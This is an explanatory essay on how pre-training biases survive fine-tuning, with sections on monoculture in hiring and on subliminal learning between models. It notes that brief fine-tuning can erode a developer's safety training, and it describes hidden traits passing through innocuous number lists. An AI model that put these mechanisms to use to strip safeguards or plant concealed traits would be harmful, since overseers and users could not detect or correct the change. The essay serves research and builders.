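*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes the bias transfer hypothesis, which is that stereotypes a model absorbs in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. The rival hypothesis is that fine-tuning data overwrites those stereotypes.

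To find out whether a product inherited a stereotype from its base model, researchers have to change either the pre-training text or the fine-tuning data and see what happens to the product. A correlation between the base model and the product isn't enough, because the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data usually come from the same society, so the product can pick up the same stereotype from fine-tuning alone.

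### Changing the base model

Steed and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model that Facebook released in 2019. In one task, the model read online biographies with the pronouns removed and guessed each person's occupation from 28 options. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies. For each occupation $y$, the measure of bias is

$$\text{TPB}_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}$$

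where TPR is the share of people in that occupation whom the model classifies correctly. A value below 1 means that it more often fails to recognise those whose biographies used "she". In the other task, the model flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Bias there meant wrongly flagging harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The researchers then altered the base model before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its representations of words, ran a debiasing algorithm, or skipped pre-training altogether and started from random parameters. These changes had little effect on bias in the biographies task. A model with no pre-training had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the normal one (a correlation of 0.93), although its accuracy was 80% instead of 86%. However much debiasing the researchers applied,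 the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". The result for toxic comments was less clear. The correlation was 0.64, and the model without pre-training was a much worse classifier.

A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, while removing a bias in the base model as large as the one for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

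In the same paper, Steed and colleagues also found evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always overwrite what the base model learned. When they balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the bias barely changed. They also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data. A model with no pre-training then lost the old pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pre-trained model kept it (0.93). The pre-trained model flagged the word "gay" as toxic even when the word appeared alone, probably because people on the web so often use it as an insult. Deleting a subject from the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't make a product neutral about it, because the model still relies on what it learned in pre-training.

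In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated both tasks at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, Google's 110-million-parameter model. As before, balancing the biographies had no effect. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words other than pronouns that hint at gender, choosing those whose representations were closest to those of "he" and "she". Deleting the top 75 from the biographies before fine-tuning reduced the bias for every occupation. A second method, which scored words along a gender direction in an older public set of word representations, worked about as well.

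A short list of words was enough to fix the bias, but only after someone had worked out which words were linked to it. An employer who had only balanced the numbers of men and women would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

### What the new data never touches

Experiments on image models explain more precisely why silence in the fine-tuning data preserves a bias. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand. It describes an image as a list of numbers $x$ and scores it as $w^\top x$, where $w$ is its list of parameters. In logistic regression, a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes $w$ by a step proportional to

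$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so the step is always a multiple of $x_i$. Fine-tuning can therefore move $w$ only in directions that the new examples contain. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, some directions never occur in them, and along those $w$ keeps exactly the value it had after pre-training.

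Deep networks are more complicated, but the researchers found much the same behaviour in them. They put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for pre-training image models, and then fine-tuned the model on other collections without yellow squares. The fine-tuned model still misclassified test images it had previously got right when the researchers added a yellow square to them. The effect was weaker when they retrained all the layers than when they retrained only the last one. Marking more of the dog photographs did not consistently change how much of the bias survived.

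Next they scattered yellow squares at random through the fine-tuning images, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last one.

Salman and colleagues also tested biases that, unlike yellow squares, could arise by accident. They pre-trained a model on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The model was still much more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, even after they had retrained every layer. They also found biases already in ImageNet. Laying a chain-link pattern over small pictures of animals and vehicles skewed the answers of models pre-trained on ImageNet, but not those of models trained from scratch on the small pictures.

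Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pre-trained one image model to tell men from women, which should make it rely heavily on gender, and three others on less gendered tasks. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 features, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. For seven features, the gendered model ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three. For the other four, the base model mattered, especially when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few examples. The choice of base model stopped affecting bias at about 512 examples for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

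They then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In the original mix, women made up 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes. The next table shows the results of raising that share, either by adding different photographs or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones. AUC measures how well the model ranks faces with the feature above faces without it (0.5 is guessing). The gap is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

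| Women's share | AUC, new photographs | Gap | AUC, reweighted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% with new photographs cut the gap by two-fifths without reducing performance. Moving to 40% nearly closed the gap but reduced performance slightly.

Another test used household objects from around the world. A model pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, recognised 8.4% of the objects after fine-tuning on 128 images, a tenth of them from a geographically diverse collection. A model pre-trained on more diverse photographs recognised 13.1%. Doubling the share of diverse images in the fine-tuning set raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. About 13 more diverse photographs in fine-tuning therefore improved accuracy more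 than diverse pre-training did, though all of these accuracies are too low for a product.

Wang and Russakovsky, who always retrained the whole network, attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explains only part of it, because the bias towards dogs also survived full retraining. Wang and Russakovsky also always gave the model examples that contradicted the bias, whereas the dog experiment gave it none. If that difference explains the rest, the two papers agree quite well.

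### Politics and gender in language models

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced political leanings from training text to finished classifier. They further pre-trained RoBERTa on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text, from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out hate speech. They then scored each model with the political compass test, which uses agreement or disagreement with 62 statements to produce a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal), but most of the other shifts were small.

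The researchers then fine-tuned the left-leaning and right-leaning versions on the same data to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table shows their scores for detecting hate speech against six of the groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
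| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Some influence of the pre-training text remained after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples. The left-leaning models were better at spotting hatred of minorities, and a right-leaning model scored best at spotting hatred of men, white people and Christians. On misinformation, models of each leaning were stricter about outlets with the opposite leaning. But most of the differences are only one to three points, and the model trained on right-leaning Reddit broke the pattern by being the worst at spotting hatred of men. A combination of classifiers with different leanings scored higher than the best single one, so a builder who knows about the leanings can make some use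 of them.

BERT and RoBERTa are older models with at most a few hundred million parameters. They fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, and builders had to fine-tune them for each task. Builders now mostly prompt much larger models that have already been through post-training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several of these in *Bias after Prompting*. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because researchers measured bias differently in the base model and in the product, so a weak correlation might only mean that the two measures didn't match.

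Their own test uses one measure throughout. Each of 3,160 sentences contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must decide which person the pronoun refers to. The bias for an occupation is how much more often the model picks it when the pronoun is male than when it is female. The table gives the average size of this bias across 40 occupations, in percentage points, before and after the developer taught the model to follow instructions.

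| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 34.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 0.98 |

Instruction tuning reduced the bias by a sixth in one model and a twentieth in the other, and left its pattern almost unchanged. This is the most direct evidence here that ordinary post-training leaves a stereotype in place.

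The correlations measure whether the same occupations still lean the same way, but a user would care at least as much about how far they lean. If tuning had cut the bias for every occupation to a tenth of its former size, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's models, presenting the task as a multiple-choice question cut the bias from 27.7 to 7.3 on sentences with only one correct answer, but the correlation with the original pattern over all sentences was still 0.98.

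Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with prompts. The best published method, which first replaces the loaded words with neutral placeholders, cut Llama 3 8B's average bias from about 28 to 6. Some other methods made Llama slightly more biased. The best method barely changed the pattern on Mistral and Falcon, so a builder can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

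### Swapping the instruction data

None of this separates the base model's influence from the instruction data's, because each model had its own base and its own instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated them by swapping the instruction data between two base models, Google's T5-11B and the Allen Institute's fully open OLMo-7B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, three times with different random seeds.

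They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, mostly errors that psychologists have found in people. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate. One version of the prompt begins with a question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score, from −1 to 1, measures how much this irrelevant question changes the answer. The researchers then compared the models' lists of 32 scores to see whether they were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

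One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to those in the other group, it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and a value near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. Grouping the models by base gave an average of 0.104. Grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 from random groups.

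The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base, and the figure for instruction data was 4%. Most of the variation between models came from neither. Some of it was due to chance, since changing only the random seed made certain biases appear or disappear.

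There are two objections to this experiment. First, to save money, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Freezing layers helped old biases survive in the image experiments, and LoRA might do the same. The researchers partly answered this objection by testing versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned in full, each on one of two instruction datasets, and these also grouped by base model. The second objection is harder to answer. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as in training text, so the experiment shows that something about the base model persists, but not that the choice of text is responsible.

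The experiment by Tice and colleagues doesn't have that weakness, because they changed only the pre-training text. They found that the effects of text about AI outlasted post-training. But their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and outsiders can't run either experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why pre-training should be so stubborn. They treat a language model as a compression program, which is reasonable because a better prediction of the next token allows a shorter encoding of the text. A program of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best overall by favouring the largest. Their theorem considers a model trained on a huge dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$, a small one $\mathcal{D}_2$ and an even smaller disturbance.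 As the disturbance grows, the model's fit to each dataset gets worse by an amount $\Delta_i$, and up to a constant factor

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. If pre-training used 2 trillion tokens and post-training used 20 million, the behaviour from post-training would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast as the behaviour from pre-training.

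That number shouldn't be taken literally. The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas in practice the disturbance comes last and may overwrite what came before. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text.

Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline later slowed, which the researchers interpreted as the model returning to its pre-trained state. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pre-training, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

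In another test, the researchers took copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained them to imitate one another. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This fits the theory, but the later copy had also had more practice at the task, which alone might explain its lower loss.

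Fine-tuning a finished model may therefore weaken the effects of its developer's post-training more easily than those of its pre-training. Someone who fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples for an unrelated purpose could weaken the developer's safeguards and expose base model behavior that users had never seen.

### What post-training can add

Some researchers go further and hold that post-training adds almost nothing. The best-known case for this is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. *LIMA* concludes that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

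A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so that part of the conclusion is hard to dispute. But larger amounts of post-training may be less superficial. Arcee's Trinity Large became far better at competition mathematics with further post-training. The ability may have been latent in the base model, but a builder who downloaded that model would not have been able to use it.

Post-training can also produce biases that the base model doesn't show. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One test offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000, worth $3,200 on average, and a certain $3,000. People tend to take the certain sum, even though they prefer the larger prize when both options are risky. Another measures whether the believability of an argument's conclusion affects the model's judgment of its logical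 validity. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction.

| Bias | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

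All nine comparisons show more bias after tuning. Results for a third bias, in which a useless extra option sways the choice, were mixed.

The base models' near-zero scores could mean that they lacked the bias, or that they didn't understand the question and picked almost at random. In the second case, post-training might have made them competent enough to display a bias they had already absorbed from human writing.

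The swapping experiment, run two years later by three of the same researchers, supports something in between. OLMo also scored about zero on the preference for certainty before tuning, but tuning moved it to −0.13, the opposite direction from humans. When the researchers swapped the instruction data for OLMo and T5, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models still scored positive. Tuning made the bias visible, but the base model largely determined its direction. *Planted in Pretraining* acknowledges other work showing that longer fine-tuning can change a model's internal mechanisms as well as strengthen existing ones.

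Corrections to a base model may also carry over to the models built on it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reduced a model's bias in an intermediate round of fine-tuning and tested whether the improvement lasted through later training on other tasks. Steed and colleagues report that the intermediate round helped. If that holds for current models, a supplier that reduces bias in its base model could spare many builders from having to do so themselves.

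Fairness trained into a base model may not survive fine-tuning, though. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, trained a small network to predict people's incomes under a constraint that made it treat men and women alike. After they fine-tuned it on more data from the same source, its internal representations of men and women had begun to separate again. Their evidence is mainly a plot from a tiny model, but a builder would still be unwise to rely on a supplier's assurance that a base model is fair.

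### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by how much of the fine-tuning data bears on the bias. A biography classifier is fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples of the exact decision it will make, so those examples outweigh what it learned in pre-training. A general instruction dataset contains almost nothing about anchoring or about which pronoun goes with which job, so those tendencies remain nearly unchanged. By the same reasoning, the huge increase in reinforcement learning since 2024 may do little to reduce stereotypes, because rewarding a model for correct proofs and working code does not directly train it to describe nurses differently.

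How easily fine-tuning can remove a bias also depends on the kind of bias. Examples can easily contradict a few associations, such as one between a yellow square and dogs. A general political slant is harder to remove because it affects the answers to thousands of questions, and nobody can write a counterexample to each. A few thousand examples also can't make up for missing knowledge. They can teach a model to be polite in Basque, but not what it would have learned from a trillion tokens of Basque.

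The builder also has to know that the bias exists. Wang and Russakovsky could correct for gender because every photograph in their data had a gender label. The successful repairs in these studies all targeted a specific bias that the researchers already suspected, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a bias that nobody has thought to measure.

### Training out Chinese censorship

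Political censorship in Chinese models is a good test of this because people knew roughly what to look for. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, either refused to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or answered with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity, an American search company, wanted to use R1 in its own product. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to remove the censorship.

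Perplexity had experts list about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. It used the list to build a classifier that picked out relevant questions from its users, which led to a training set of about 40,000 prompts in several languages, with factual answers. The company tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reported that the censorship was almost entirely gone, with no loss in mathematics or reasoning.

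Rager, Wendler and colleagues checked this independently in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Instead of starting from a list, their program searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss by writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of both companies' models. DeepSeek's showed clear signs of having been trained to censor, while Perplexity's full version did not. But some of the refusals came back when they quantised Perplexity's model, storing each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Perplexity's training had evidently hidden part of the censorship without erasing it, so a builder who downloaded the smaller file could have got a model that behaved differently from the one Perplexity tested.

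The 70-billion-parameter model also shows that a model's bias need not come from pre-training. DeepSeek made the model by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model. DeepSeek's later training added the censorship, on top of whatever Meta had chosen to put in. The origin of R1's own censorship is less certain, because Chinese web text is censored before any developer collects it. Fine-tuning on forty thousand prompts can teach a model to answer a question about Tiananmen, but it can't supply all the Chinese writing on the subject that censors deleted before anyone could train on it.

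## What happens when many products share one base model

When many organisations use products built on the same base model to judge the same people, a flaw in that model can also lead all of them to wrongly reject the same person. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with such a product, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten products make the same errors, the chance is 10%.

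Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference. Even if only a tenth of each employer's wrongful rejections come from a flaw common to all ten products, 1% of good applicants are rejected by all ten employers, a hundred million times as many as with independent errors.

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

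### One vendor and 156 employers

The best real-world data come from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics trained a model for each client, using some of the client's staff as examples of good candidates, but the models relied on largely the same games. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications.

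If every model had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, and 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual shares were 10% and 4%. Part of the gap may exist because people who get a job stop applying, so the researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited each person to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

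For comparison, they reexamined an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Applicants were rejected by every firm about as often as expected by chance. However, the CVs that counted as one applicant were not identical, which could make the firms' decisions look more independent than they were. The pymetrics models were also not language models, and they shared a vendor and a set of game scores rather than a base model.

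### How a more accurate system can make hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can also be worse off when they share a system, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The ranking comes either from the firm's own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the expected quality of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm and its human staff, respectively. Let $U_{AH}$ be the expected quality of the second firm's hire when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses its staff, with $U_{AA}$, $U_{HA}$ and $U_{HH}$ defined in the same way.

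Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well either way. Each firm has an even chance of going first, so

$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH}$$

The left side is the total quality of both hires when both firms use the algorithm. A firm that relies on its staff does better if its rival does too, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best candidate behind. This means $U_{AH} < U_{HH}$, and therefore

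$$U_A + U_{AA} < U_H + U_{HH}$$

Both firms would have hired better people, on average, if neither had used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to choose it, but the total quality of their hires is still lower than if neither did.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a firm does better when its rival's list is less accurate. The second is that when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. Without the second assumption, a firm would lose nothing by copying its rival's list.

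Whether the assumptions hold depends on how ranking errors arise. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a list makes no difference. The losses are small in the examples Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. One loss is about 4%, and in a case with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, the firms gain by sharing it.

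Later work suggests the danger is fairly limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objections fail and that the better ones, such as the loss of independent information, are not decisive.

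### Testing whether a shared base model causes shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{model } i \text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than chance would predict. In the ten-employer example, $H$ is 1 if the employers' errors are independent and a billion if they are fully shared.

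They first tested the effect of sharing training data. One model predicted whether a loan was good and another whether it was large, using data from 1,000 German loan contracts. Other models predicted employment, income and health insurance, using a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. The models for each dataset were trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples. Sharing records usually raised $H$ but left the error rates almost unchanged. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss most of it.

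The results for shared base models were mixed. One experiment tested models on two tasks, spotting earrings and spotting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers built some pairs of models on CLIP, an OpenAI image model, and trained others from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The pairs trained from scratch failed the same people more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP had learned from a far larger collection of images, which kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of the celebrity photographs. A shared base model may therefore replace a worse kind of sharing, in which everyone trains on the same small dataset.

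How builders adapted the base model also mattered. Failures coincided more when the researchers froze CLIP and trained only a final layer than when they fine-tuned all of it. The same was true of RoBERTa on four text classification tasks. But when they used a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters untouched, failures coincided about as much as with full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters doesn't reliably predict the number of shared failures. The text experiments included no models trained from scratch, so they can't show whether sharing RoBERTa was harmful.

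### Subliminal learning

There is one effect for which a shared base model clearly matters. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
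2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief's tests with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student started from different models. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a common starting point helps. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the number lists changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the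 teacher's, measured by squared error, moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of $J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves towards it, whatever the training text is about. $\Delta$ has no particular meaning in a model with different parameters.

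Skills can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the more successful version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They used small open models whose pre-training differed in known ways and counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among those students.

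| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually much weaker, but it was too common to be chance. It was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, and the preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs. This matters most for developers that distil their own models.

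Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it often depended on giving the student the same opening instructions in testing as in training. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Most of the evidence concerns trivial preferences. Still, if a builder fine-tunes an open model on text from another product with the same base, the model could acquire traits that no one would find by reading the text.

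### Models from different developers also agree

If the ten employers in the example each chose a different developer's model, it would help less than one might expect, because those models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 33%. In a second collection of 349 open models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

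In the second collection, two models agreed 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. In the first, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Public information doesn't always show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

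Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Many models give the same wrong answer when it looks plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, every good model is marked wrong for the same correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason for the confident mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of research on creative writing in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that much of the measured similarity between models' responses came from answering the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for that.

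But models also agree on tasks without an answer key. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that different models' ratings of classroom teaching matched one another much better than they matched human experts' ratings. The cause could be shared web text, similar training methods or both.

Taking a vote among several models is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but wrong answers won the vote too often.

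Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) studied at which stage of training models come to agree with each other. They had ten open models, each from a different developer, choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Random choices would exclude about 1% of applicants. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the same models after post-training excluded 17.3%.

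Much of the agreement therefore appeared after pre-training, in models that had no common base. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to better judgement, because post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one.

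A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that fewer applicants are rejected everywhere when firms use models from several developers. In the simulation, twenty firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms use one model with the same prompt, 75% of applicants get no interview. If the firms use models picked at random from a group of 20, made by five companies, about 20% get none. That is still far more than the 0.3% who would get none if the firms ranked applicants independently at random, though some of the 20% may be unsuitable for the job.

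The simulation also shows a benefit of monoculture that the ten-employer example leaves out. Firms still have to fill their jobs, so when they all want the same person, that person accepts one offer and the other firms turn to other applicants. When Kim and colleagues included this, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked applicants at random.

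## What developers control after a model is trained

Once pre-training ends, nobody can change the text a model was trained on, but the company that holds the parameters can still retire the model, raise its price or change how it answers. How much this affects developers who build on the model depends on the form in which they get it.

| Form of access | Example | Inspect the training data | Change the model | Keep a copy | Keep using it |
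|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | Until the developer retires it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 mini | No | Only in the ways the developer offers | No | Until the developer retires the underlying model |
| Open weights | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the licence |
| Fully open model | Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the licence |

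A customer of a hosted model can write prompts and filter the output, as GPT-3's first customers could. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer also uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. The new parameters stay on the developer's servers, so the customer pays for a model it can't download.

With open weights, a builder doesn't depend on one host. It can run the model on its own chips or pay any company that offers it, and can freely train it further, but usually can't look up the training text. A fully open model comes with that text, so a builder can search it and, in principle, remove a source and train again from scratch. Repeating the training of Apertus, a fully open model, would cost about $10 million in rented chips, which most builders can't afford.

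According to AWS, customers of its Nova Forge service start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own text with training data that Amazon has selected. *Amazon Steps Forward* puts the price at $100,000 a year. Customers get some influence over the later part of pre-training for far less than the $20 million Arcee spent, but the finished model still runs on Amazon's servers.

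### Getting hold of the base model

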